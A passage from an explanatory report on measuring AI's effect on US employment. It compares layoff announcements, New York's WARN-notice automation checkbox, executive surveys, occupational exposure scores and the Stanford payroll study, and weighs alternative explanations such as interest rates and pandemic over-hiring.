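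The form itself may discourage employers from answering. Lawyers disagree about whether employers have to answer. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory. The National Law Review's article points out that New York never amended the statute to match the new question, so employers may wonder whether it is optional. They may also be unsure whether their software counts as "automation", or whether it has to be the only reason for the layoffs or just a contributing one. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

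There is some reason to take the answers at face value. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* reports that the labor department's staff often contact employers who have filed, and sometimes audit them. Felice Ekelman, an employment lawyer at Jackson Lewis, thought this could discourage employers from hiding AI's role behind a more innocent reason such as cost-cutting, since officials could interview the people who lost their jobs. Interviews would work well where software had visibly taken over someone's tasks, but badly where a job was cut to free up money for AI, because the dismissed worker has no way to know what the company did with the salary.

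Even if every employer answered honestly, the notices would miss many job losses. New York's rules generally cover a mass layoff if, within 30 days, it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least a third of the people at the site, or at least 250 regardless of the share. An office of 300 could therefore dismiss 90 people across several departments in a month without meeting either threshold. *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women* (LaMantia, 2026) reports that Molly Kinder, who co-chairs the governor's commission on the future of work, expects that AI may eliminate office jobs one or two at a time, unlike a factory closure. If she's right, layoff notices would be a very poor way to detect those losses.

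Unfilled posts do not appear on the form. Larger employers would be asked about those too under a bill that New York's legislature passed in 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

### Confidential surveys

Executives have less reason to distort the truth in surveys that don't publish their company's name. The largest such survey is reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the source of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) result that Rogelberg reported. It covered nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers in four countries, including the US. The research teams, three of them at central banks, asked the same questions in each country between November 2025 and January 2026. They used stratified samples, selecting firms from different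 groups so that the results would represent the economy and not just the companies most eager to talk about AI.

Of these firms, 69% used AI in some way, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that 89% of executives saw no effect on labor productivity, nearly as many as saw none on employment. So the typical firm has adopted AI but has seen no effect on its employment or labor productivity.

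The executives expected this to change over the next three years, with AI reducing employment at their firms by 0.7% and raising productivity by 1.4% on average. About 60% still expected no effect on jobs, around 15% expected a reduction of less than 5%, and about 5% expected a larger one. American executives forecast a larger average reduction of 1.2%. The roughly 3,000 US employees who were also surveyed instead expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

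The executives expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. The US has roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, so a 1.2% reduction across the sector would be about 1.6 million. If two-thirds of that came from reduced hiring, about a million jobs would disappear without a layoff, and neither Challenger's count of announcements nor the WARN notices filed with New York's labor department would include them. The forecast may well be wrong, but the executives who made it will also be making the decisions.

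Other surveys have found similar results. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), almost two-thirds of managers expected the availability of AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. On balance, the rest expected to hire less, especially at entry level. On a scale where 3 meant no effect and lower numbers meant less hiring, the 1,247 answers about entry-level hiring averaged 2.68. Among firms that answered both questions, answers about experienced staff averaged 0.14 points higher. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it reflects planned rather than actual hiring.

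The Federal Reserve Bank of New York regularly surveys businesses in its region. Its *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reports that 40% of service firms had used AI in the previous six months, up from 25% a year earlier. Only 1% said they had laid off workers because of AI, while 13% expected to do so in the next six months. Many of these firms operate in New York, where employers left the state's checkbox blank. A year of blank checkboxes looks less suspicious if only about 1% of service firms had made AI layoffs and many of those layoffs were too small to require a notice.

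Confidential answers also have weaknesses. To know that AI had "no effect", an executive would have to compare the firm's payroll with what it would have been without AI, and few companies work that out. A finance chief may never hear that another team decided not to replace a copywriter. Small effects are especially easy to miss, since a 0.5% reduction in a 200-person firm's workforce would be one person.

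These surveys also mostly count firms, whereas Challenger counts jobs. Most companies are small, and even a sample of larger ones includes few very large ones. *AI Survey Appendix* reports that only 22.6% of the 722 companies in a Richmond Fed survey of finance chiefs had 500 or more employees. A survey could correctly find no effect at 90% of firms while a few very large employers eliminated tens of thousands of jobs. The 142,393 cuts in Challenger's count for 2026 equal only about 0.1% of US jobs, so even if AI had caused all of them, most executives in a representative sample would have had none to report.

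### Surveys about cuts made in anticipation

One survey of executives gave a very different result. In December 2025, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan asked 1,006 executives around the world whether their organizations had reduced headcount because of AI, and separated cuts made in anticipation of AI from cuts that followed its actual use. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, published in the Harvard Business Review in January 2026, gives the results. Low-to-moderate reductions in anticipation of AI were reported by 39% of executives, and large ones by another 21%. A further 29% said they were hiring fewer people than normal in anticipation of AI. Only 2% reported large reductions because of AI they had actually implemented.

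Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in the same months, and fewer than 10% reported any effect on employment. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that 60% of employers had cut staff because of AI.

The surveys' results differ partly because they asked different questions. Yotzov and colleagues asked about AI's effect on employment, in a survey about firms' use of the technology. An executive who cut 50 jobs because she expects a chatbot to be good enough to do the work next year could reasonably answer that AI has had no effect so far. Davenport and Srinivasan asked directly about cuts made in anticipation of AI, so the same executive would have said yes. Under the broad definition of an AI-caused job loss, her second answer is more informative.

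But wording alone can't explain a gap this large, so the two groups of respondents must also have differed. Yotzov and colleagues sampled firms to represent whole economies, including many small firms, while a poll of global executives is likely to reach more people at big companies with AI programs. If 60% of all employers had cut staff in anticipation of AI, weekly unemployment claims would probably not have fallen a year later to their lowest level since 1969. The 60% is best treated as a figure about the sort of company that takes part in such polls.

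The ratio between the answers is more believable than their levels. Among executives who had made large AI-related cuts, about ten had acted on expectations for every one who had acted on results. The same people answered both parts of the question, so a sample tilted towards AI enthusiasts doesn't easily explain that difference.

### How one company can give three honest answers

Suppose an insurer with 2,000 employees in New York announces that it will cut 400 jobs by 2030 and gives AI and weak demand as the reasons. Challenger may record all 400 as AI job cuts in the month of the announcement.

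In the first year, 60 people leave and the insurer replaces none of them. It files no WARN notice, because it hasn't laid anyone off. That winter, a central bank surveys the insurer's finance chief. He answers that AI has had no effect on employment over the past three years, since the claims software is still in testing and the people who left would have left anyway. He predicts that AI will reduce employment by more than 5% over the next three years. The following spring, the insurer lays off 250 people in one month, which does require a notice. The form has a box to check if automation contributed. The human resources director leaves it blank because the software still isn't handling claims.

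The public count is now 400, the state's count is zero, and the survey records one more firm with no effect. None of these people lied, although one could dispute the finance chief's account of the 60 unfilled posts and the human resources director's account of the layoff. If the insurer would have kept 100 of the 400 jobs without AI, the correct number is 100, which appears in none of the three records.

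Real employers also have motives to say more about AI to investors and less to regulators, which would widen the gap further. The example shows only that the gap is poor evidence of how much they do this. A better way to catch a company misdescribing its reasons would be to compare its answers to the same question about the same layoff. New York's form could in principle allow this. An employer would be contradicting itself if it told reporters that AI had replaced a particular team and then left the box blank for that team.

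The representative surveys deserve the most weight for the economy as a whole, because they include firms that never make announcements and cover hiring as well as layoffs. Challenger's count is better evidence of what large employers are planning and how they want to present those plans. New York's count of zero is weaker evidence than either until the state explains what its question means.

### What the federal government learned from asking

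Through its Mass Layoff Statistics program, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely asked employers the reasons for mass layoffs from the mid-1990s until 2013. It ended the program because of automatic federal spending cuts.

The program worked in the opposite order to the modern counts, establishing that people had lost their jobs before asking why. When at least 50 people from one employer filed claims for unemployment benefits within five weeks, state officials contacted the employer to ask whether the job losses would last more than 30 days and what the reason was. An employer couldn't inflate the total with a plan for the distant future, or avoid being counted by announcing nothing. The bureau published totals and kept employers' names confidential, so employers had little to gain from giving a reason that would impress people.

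Employers could give automation as a reason for a layoff, and few did. Machines may rarely have caused mass layoffs, but the bureau's experience with another controversial cause, the movement of jobs overseas, suggests some caution about that conclusion. An employer who moved a production line abroad might give reorganization or cost as the main reason, so recording only one main reason for each layoff could hide the move.

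In 2004 the bureau began asking employers separately whether a large layoff involved moving work to another of the company's sites or to a different company. It asked this whatever main reason the employer had given, unless the layoff was seasonal. If work had moved, it also asked whether the new location was abroad and how many of the job losses were due to the move. In the first quarter of that year, employers linked fewer than 5,000 of about 239,000 job losses in these layoffs, or about 2%, to work moving overseas.

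This didn't settle the argument about offshoring. The program covered only layoffs that produced at least 50 claims, so it missed companies that moved work gradually or expanded abroad instead of at home. Employers could often tell officials that work had moved, but not how many of the job losses resulted from it.

Both problems would affect a similar question about AI, probably more severely, because a manager can see that a production line has moved to Mexico, whereas AI more often takes over a few hours of each person's week. Still, asking about one specific change and then about the number of jobs is better than asking for a main reason, and starting from benefit claims is better than starting from press releases. New York has adopted part of the first idea. It asks employers about automation separately and asks them to name the technology, but it doesn't ask how many of the jobs would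 have remained without it.

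## Comparing workers more and less exposed to AI

Economists can also look for AI's effect on jobs without asking employers. If AI is eliminating jobs, employment should weaken most in the occupations whose work AI can do. Researchers score each occupation for its exposure to AI, group workers by score, and compare how employment in each group changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They use payroll records or household surveys, so their estimates can include job cuts that employers never announced and positions they left unfilled.

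### How an occupation gets its score

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. The score economists use most comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Eloundou and colleagues. In 2023 they had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality.

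Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, explain how those judgments become numbers. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could halve the time on its own, 0.5 if it would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if AI could not save that much time. Mouchel and colleagues then weight each task by its share of working time:

occupation's exposure = sum of (share of working time × task score)

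Suppose a clerk spends 40% of her time on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that score 0.5, and the rest on tasks that score 0. Her occupation's exposure is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. That score doesn't mean AI will do 55% of her job, or that her employer uses AI.

The 0.5 weight is a convention. The clerk's score would be 0.40 if tasks that need extra software counted for nothing, and 0.70 if they counted in full. Mouchel and colleagues built a newer index with seven AI models and found that the choice of weight determined whether their index counted more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings did. They argue that no data can settle this choice, because it depends on how much credit to give AI for software that nobody has built yet.

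Other scores measure what people use AI for. Anthropic matches conversations with its model Claude to O\*NET tasks and publishes the results as the Anthropic Economic Index. These scores don't rely on guesses about what AI could do, but a task may rarely appear in the conversations either because AI can't help with it or because people use another company's product for it. In the version that Mouchel and colleagues used, only 7.6% of the tasks they matched had a score above zero. That version also gives zero to any task that Eloundou's ratings class as beyond AI's abilities, however often people use Claude for it, so it is not an independent check on those ratings.

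### From scores to an estimate

Suppose that in November 2022 there were 100 workers in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones, and that by 2026 there are 90 in the exposed occupations and 108 in the less exposed ones. We can't infer much about AI from the loss of 10 exposed jobs alone, because employment might have changed for other reasons.

The usual solution is a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the two groups:

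−10% − (+8%) = −18 percentage points

The less exposed group is used to estimate how employment in exposed occupations would have changed without AI. If exposed occupations had also grown by 8%, they would have 108 workers instead of 90, so their employment is about 17% lower than it would have been (90 ÷ 108 − 1 = −16.7%). The exposed group lost only 10 of its 100 jobs, and total employment fell by just 2, from 200 to 198, so the 17% gap is not the share of jobs lost.

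To treat the gap as AI's effect, a researcher has to assume that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Higher interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic or trends that began before ChatGPT could all make that assumption false. Even if it is true, the gap doesn't reveal how many jobs AI eliminated, because AI may also have affected the less exposed group. All three of the following cases end with 90 and 108 workers and so produce the same 17% gap:

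| What AI did | Workers in each group without AI | Total jobs lost to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated jobs only in exposed occupations | 108 and 108 | 18 |
| Pushed 9 people from exposed into less exposed occupations | 99 and 99 | 0 |
| Eliminated jobs in both groups, but more in exposed ones | 110 and 110 | 22 |

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which first appeared in August 2025. A version revised a year later (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows employment through June 2026, using payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. The main advantage of such data is size. The government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, far too few to tell a trend from noise.

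The main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, all full-time employees under 70 at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021. Following the same firms avoids counting existing jobs at new ADP clients as new jobs, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. Including those firms gave similar results.

About 30% of the records lack a job title. Where possible, the researchers filled the gap with the same worker's title from another month. This increased the estimated decline in employment among the most exposed young workers from 8% to 12%.

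Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou's scores. The least exposed fifth includes housekeepers, plumbers and construction laborers. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers, but its largest occupation in the payroll sample is chief executives. Nobody seems to expect AI to replace most chief executives soon, so a high score is not a forecast of job losses.

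The first of the paper's six main findings is that it found no widespread displacement of workers across the economy. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. An earlier analysis by the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings, a think tank, had a similar result. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure remained steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

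The second fact is that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. So their employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the same exposed occupations. A general slump in those occupations is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should have hurt older workers too. The third fact is that the young workers' gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

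Fourth, the gap comes mainly from hiring. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in less exposed ones, but firms cut hiring more for the exposed jobs. If AI is responsible, most of the people affected are applicants who never got an offer. There is also some evidence of layoffs. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes Californian data in which unemployment claims rose among highly exposed workers who were highly educated or who worked in San Francisco or in the technology sector. The researchers who compiled the data warn that other economic changes could explain the rise.

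For the fifth fact, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic index, which separates conversations that automate a task from those that complement the user's own work. Asking Claude to format a document counts as automation, while asking it to explain a concept or check a draft counts as complementary use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, each additional standard deviation of automation (a measure of how much occupations vary) was associated with about 10% lower employment growth. Complementary use had no significant relationship with their employment, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence about how AI might be responsible, because there is no obvious reason why other causes, such as higher borrowing costs, would affect occupations differently depending on whether AI automates or complements the work.

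The sixth fact is that base pay has changed much less than employment. But the payroll data exclude bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many of the most exposed jobs. Employers could have cut those without it appearing in the data.

### Comparing workers at the same firm

The 19% gap mixes together firms of all kinds. If young people in exposed occupations happened to work at firms that were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the comparison would wrongly blame AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared different groups of workers at the same firm in the same month. For each age group, they estimated this equation:

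log(expected employment) = α(firm, exposure group) + β(firm, month) + γ(exposure group, month)

- **α** is a firm's normal level of employment in each exposure group. A hospital always has more nurses than programmers, and this term stops that from affecting the result.
- **β** is the firm-by-month effect. It removes anything that changes all of a firm's exposure groups by the same proportion in a given month, such as a lost contract or a general hiring freeze.
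- **γ** is the estimate of interest. It measures how much employment in an exposure group has changed since November 2022, compared with the least exposed group at the same firm.

Suppose a firm starts with 20 young workers in its least exposed jobs and 20 in its most exposed. If a hiring freeze reduces both groups to 16, the firm-by-month effect absorbs the whole decline and γ is zero. If the most exposed group instead falls to 12 while the other falls to 16, the most exposed group ends up 25% smaller than the other, and γ measures that gap. The equation uses logarithms because they turn proportional changes into differences. Zero has no logarithm, so the equation was fitted with a Poisson regression, which can handle groups with no workers.

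Firm-by-month effects can't remove a shock that hits the same occupation at every firm, such as a fall in demand for accountants. They can also remove part of AI's real effect. If a company uses AI to run every department with fewer people, the firm-by-month effects absorb that reduction in staff as a general contraction of the firm.

With these controls, young workers' employment by June 2026 was about 7% lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, and about 11% lower in the second most exposed fifth. Both estimates are statistically significant but much smaller than the raw gap. The most exposed group also did better than the next one down, which is a little odd, although the difference could be chance.

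The headline figure in August 2025, a 13% relative decline, came from the version with firm-by-month effects, whereas the 19% is the raw gap. Saying that the effect rose from 13% to 19% therefore compares two different measures. The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison, using the strict August 2025 rules about which firms to include. It gives a figure for the earlier release equivalent to 11%, slightly below the headline.

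| Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 | Data to July 2025 | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw: two most exposed fifths against the other three | 15% | 19% |
| Same firm: most exposed fifth against the least | 11% | 5%, not statistically significant |
| Same firm: second most exposed fifth against the least | 10% | 12% |

The raw gap widened while the same-firm estimate for the most exposed workers fell by half. The researchers had also improved how they link ADP's occupation codes to the exposure scores and begun filling in missing codes. These changes affected the same-firm estimates more than the raw figures. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The 19% figure is a sound description of what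 happened in the sample, but the evidence that differences between firms don't explain it is weaker than it was a year earlier.

### What a 19% gap means in jobs

The study's figures can be used to express the gap as jobs within its sample. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and 43 were in the other three. By June 2026, the more exposed group had shrunk to about 51 and the less exposed group had grown to about 47, so total employment in the age group had fallen by only 2%.

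If exposed occupations had grown as fast as the others, they would have had about 63 young workers instead of 51, a shortfall of 12 for every 100 at the start. But 12 is the number of jobs AI eliminated only if the less exposed occupations would have grown just as much without AI. Some of their growth may have come from young people who would otherwise have become programmers or accountants, in which case the true loss is smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often employees switched between exposure groups. That check misses graduates who never got a first job in an exposed occupation and took a less exposed one instead, because they appear in the data only as new hires. It also misses people who went to firms outside the sample.

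Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, so even the full shortfall would equal only about 1% of the sample's total employment. AI could therefore have a large effect on one group of young people without causing visible displacement in the economy as a whole.

Applying the 19% to all young Americans would be a mistake because ADP's payroll data overrepresents large firms and jobs exposed to AI. The paper compares this data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll data, employment of young workers grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was only 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

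The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than their less exposed peers and the payroll data show them doing slightly worse. Part of the disagreement may come from changes the Census Bureau made to the survey's population weights. Without those weights, the survey's national gap is nearly 5 points, still far below the 13 points in ADP's payroll data. The payroll results are therefore much more credible for white-collar industries than for the country as a whole.

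The study also cannot identify AI as the cause of any particular layoff. ADP removes firms' names before sharing the data, so the researchers can't tell which employers had adopted AI. As the closest substitute, they grouped states by how heavily people there use Claude. The decline among young workers in the most exposed jobs was largest, at about 19%, in the states with the heaviest use. That is what we would expect if AI were the cause, but those states may also have different industries. Even a perfect estimate of AI's average effect would not show what caused an individual outcome. If AI reduced the hiring of young accountants by a tenth, a particular firm might still have turned down an applicant because it had lost a client.

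### How much the exposure measure matters

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure scores, some of which predate ChatGPT. Each time, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth and grew in the least exposed. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025) studied a wider range of outcomes, and its results were also similar across five measures from four research papers.

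This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores tend to rank occupations in much the same way. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that three of them are highly correlated. Almost any method, for example, rates programmers as more exposed than plumbers. If all the scores share a mistake, such as treating office work as exposed when something else is hurting it, repeating the analysis with each score won't reveal the mistake.

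Exposure scores based on usage are less stable. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same difference-in-differences analysis on the same 13.1 million survey responses from 2015 to 2024, changing only the exposure measure. They tried ten measures, built from people's use of Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. All ten associated higher exposure with lower employment, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points lower using the latest.

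The likely reason is that people who use Claude differ greatly from the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those through its business service. A score based on these conversations reflects who uses Claude as well as what AI can do. When Yin and Ogut combined Eloundou's ratings with consumer conversations, they found a significant negative effect on employment. With business conversations, the effect was positive but not statistically significant, so it is better read as no clear effect than as evidence that AI creates jobs.

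After the scores were adjusted to match the actual mix of occupations in the workforce, the estimate from one widely used Claude-based score shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate from Copilot, whose users are more typical of the workforce, shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant.

This criticism weakens the Stanford study's finding about automation more than its 19% gap. The study measured the gap using Eloundou's ratings, which do not depend on who uses a particular product. The automation finding is based entirely on conversations with Claude. It held up in several later releases of the Anthropic index, but those used data from the same company's users.

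Eloundou's ratings have a different problem. GPT-4 made them in 2023, and AI systems can now do much more, so some occupations in the "less exposed" group may now be quite exposed. If AI is also reducing employment in those occupations, the gap between the groups understates AI's effect.

The unit of comparison matters too. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts two studies of US data. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries within states immediately after ChatGPT's release, although some of that decline may have begun earlier. Both could be right, since a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners. SIEPR reports that other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young exposed workers in the US and the UK. The findings for young workers are thus fairly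 consistent in direction, but their size varies a good deal with the data and the exposure score.

The choice of score also affects who appears to need help. In Yin and Ogut's unadjusted ranking, statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are among the most exposed workers. After the adjustment, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers take their place. If a government distributed a $10 billion retraining fund by the unadjusted ranking, 39% of the money would go to occupations that do not count as exposed in the adjusted ranking.

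## Other explanations for the same losses, and how they are tested

Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI reveals its effect only if nothing else hit the more exposed ones harder after 2022. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, as Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) recounts. Technology firms also ended their pandemic hiring spree, a tax change made software developers more expensive to employ, and employers generally began hiring less. Any of these changes could have hit the more exposed occupations harder, making it a confounder, a factor that moves together with AI exposure and produces the same pattern.

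The Stanford payroll study's 19% employment gap among workers aged 22 to 25 is the result that most needs explaining. An explanation other than AI has to account for why older workers in exposed occupations had no such gap, and why the young workers' gap was still widening in June 2026.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, the decline should have started only after employers had AI to use. Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) checked this in *Looking for the Ladder*, using 238 million US job postings. They found that postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

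They also think the next part of the decline came too quickly for AI to have caused it. Almost half of the job losses among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for companies. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in blaming unemployment on something else, but researchers with other data have found a similar starting date.

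*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used state unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that a worker in each group of occupations would be claiming benefits. In the most exposed groups, that risk began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. An earlier AI tool is unlikely to have caused the rise. GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, became publicly available in June 2022, but the risk also rose early for office support staff, engineers and lawyers.

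Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends diverged before ChatGPT, and they measured the divergence in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level.

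By these figures, exposed jobs lost ground no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it, at roughly 5 points a year. AI could be responsible for the last 17 points only if the decline would otherwise have stopped, or at least slowed. That is plausible if the earlier fall was only the pandemic boom unwinding, but nobody observed what would have happened without AI.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded that the losses before 2024 were at least partly due to other factors. When they compared workers at the same firm, the decline became notable only in 2024. That timing fits the AI explanation better than an earlier start would, because by then the models had improved and more firms were using them. They also pointed out that the same-firm estimate had grown to 16% by October 2025. After the August 2026 data revision,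 however, it was only about 7% for the most exposed fifth, so this part of their defense is now much weaker.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies the same method where AI can't have had an effect. If a researcher pretends that ChatGPT came out in 2019 and still finds that it hurt exposed jobs, the method must be measuring something else.

Iscenko and Curto Millet apply a version of this test to the hiring slump of early 2020, which generative AI could not have caused. Postings also fell more for exposed occupations than for others during that slump, and they conclude that exposed jobs are more sensitive to downturns. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records from the same period that hiring fell less in exposed jobs, presumably because office staff could work from home while restaurants closed. The pandemic downturn was too unusual to be a good placebo.

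Researchers can also use a group of people as the placebo. Frank and colleagues looked at recent graduates' first jobs in millions of LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had, and this shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release. They found no shortfall in the least exposed tenth of jobs, as we would expect if AI were responsible. But when they sorted jobs by salary instead, the same graduates had taken fewer of the better-paid ones, and this pattern was if anything clearer. These graduates seem to have had less access to good jobs in general, whether or not AI could do the work.

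### Higher interest rates

Higher interest rates make expansion more expensive, especially in some industries. About 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard these sectors as the most sensitive to the cost of capital. If they are right, exposed jobs would have declined in 2022 even without AI and should recover as rates fall. If AI were the cause, lower rates would be no reason to expect a recovery.

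Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with 2020 estimates by Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. On this measure, occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but little exposed to AI. They then controlled for rate sensitivity, which means comparing more and less exposed occupations that are about equally sensitive. The table shows the results with this and other controls. Each figure is the gap in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25.

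| Control | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Interest rate sensitivity | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (borderline significance) | −5.9 (not significant) |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

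Controlling for interest rates hardly changes the gap, but the control may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates behind it come from before 2020 and mostly reflect how rates affect the production of goods. The estimates also don't distinguish young workers, who may be more vulnerable than their older colleagues.

Frank and colleagues used the Federal Reserve's actual policy rate instead and got the opposite result. Unemployment risk in exposed occupations appeared to rise strongly after ChatGPT's release when they ignored interest rates, but the apparent effect of the release became statistically insignificant when they let the effect of rates vary with exposure. This is a strong reason not to treat November 2022 as a clean dividing line. It is weaker evidence that rates were the real cause, because rates rose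 for the first time in years at almost the same time as ChatGPT appeared. Only a few months in 2022 and the later decline in rates can be used to separate the two effects statistically.

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found in Census Bureau data on employers and their workers that early-career employment in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the 10 quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025 may be due to the monetary policy shocks of 2023 and earlier.

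High interest rates also fit the early losses better than the recent ones. *‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that young workers' employment fell 3.8% in highly exposed occupations in the year to April 2026 and grew 2% in the least exposed. Rates had peaked long before then. They may still have been high enough to discourage hiring, as Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* suggests, but that doesn't easily explain why exposed jobs kept falling further behind less exposed ones.

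### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and their occupations score high on AI exposure. Postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then dropped. Job losses from over-hiring should be largest at technology firms and end once those firms have shed the extra staff. AI could keep reducing employment below the old level in any industry with enough office work.

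The payroll data favor the AI explanation on both points. The decline continued past the pre-pandemic baseline. Excluding computer occupations left Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate essentially unchanged, and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller. In any case, high-tech industries employ only 9.9% of the college-educated workforce, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, which found no large AI-induced losses in those industries either.

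Over-hiring is therefore a poor explanation for the whole gap. It may still be the real reason for a particular layoff, as Irenic argued in Snap's case. Companies also don't necessarily return to the 2018–2019 baseline, and one that hired too many people in 2021 may have overcorrected.

### The tax on software research

Until 2022, US companies could deduct the cost of research, including the salaries of software developers, in the year they spent the money. Section 174 of the tax code then required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Under the old rule, a start-up that spent its entire $1 million in revenue on developers would have no taxable profit. If it could deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it would have a taxable profit of $800,000 and owe $168,000 at the 21% federal rate, even though it had no money left.

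The timing fits, since the tax change took effect just as demand for developers began to fall. But the tax rule gives a bank no reason to hire fewer customer service representatives, whereas AI does. The gap also remains when computer occupations and technology firms are excluded, which, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, counts against the tax as a general explanation. And the gap kept widening after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025. The tax may still have mattered a good deal for software developers alone. Frank and colleagues list it as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment.

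### Offshoring and remote work

The easiest jobs to move abroad are those that people can do entirely on a computer, and much the same jobs have high AI exposure scores. AI could also reduce employment among bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, whose jobs are exposed too, but offshoring should not, because those jobs require someone to be there.

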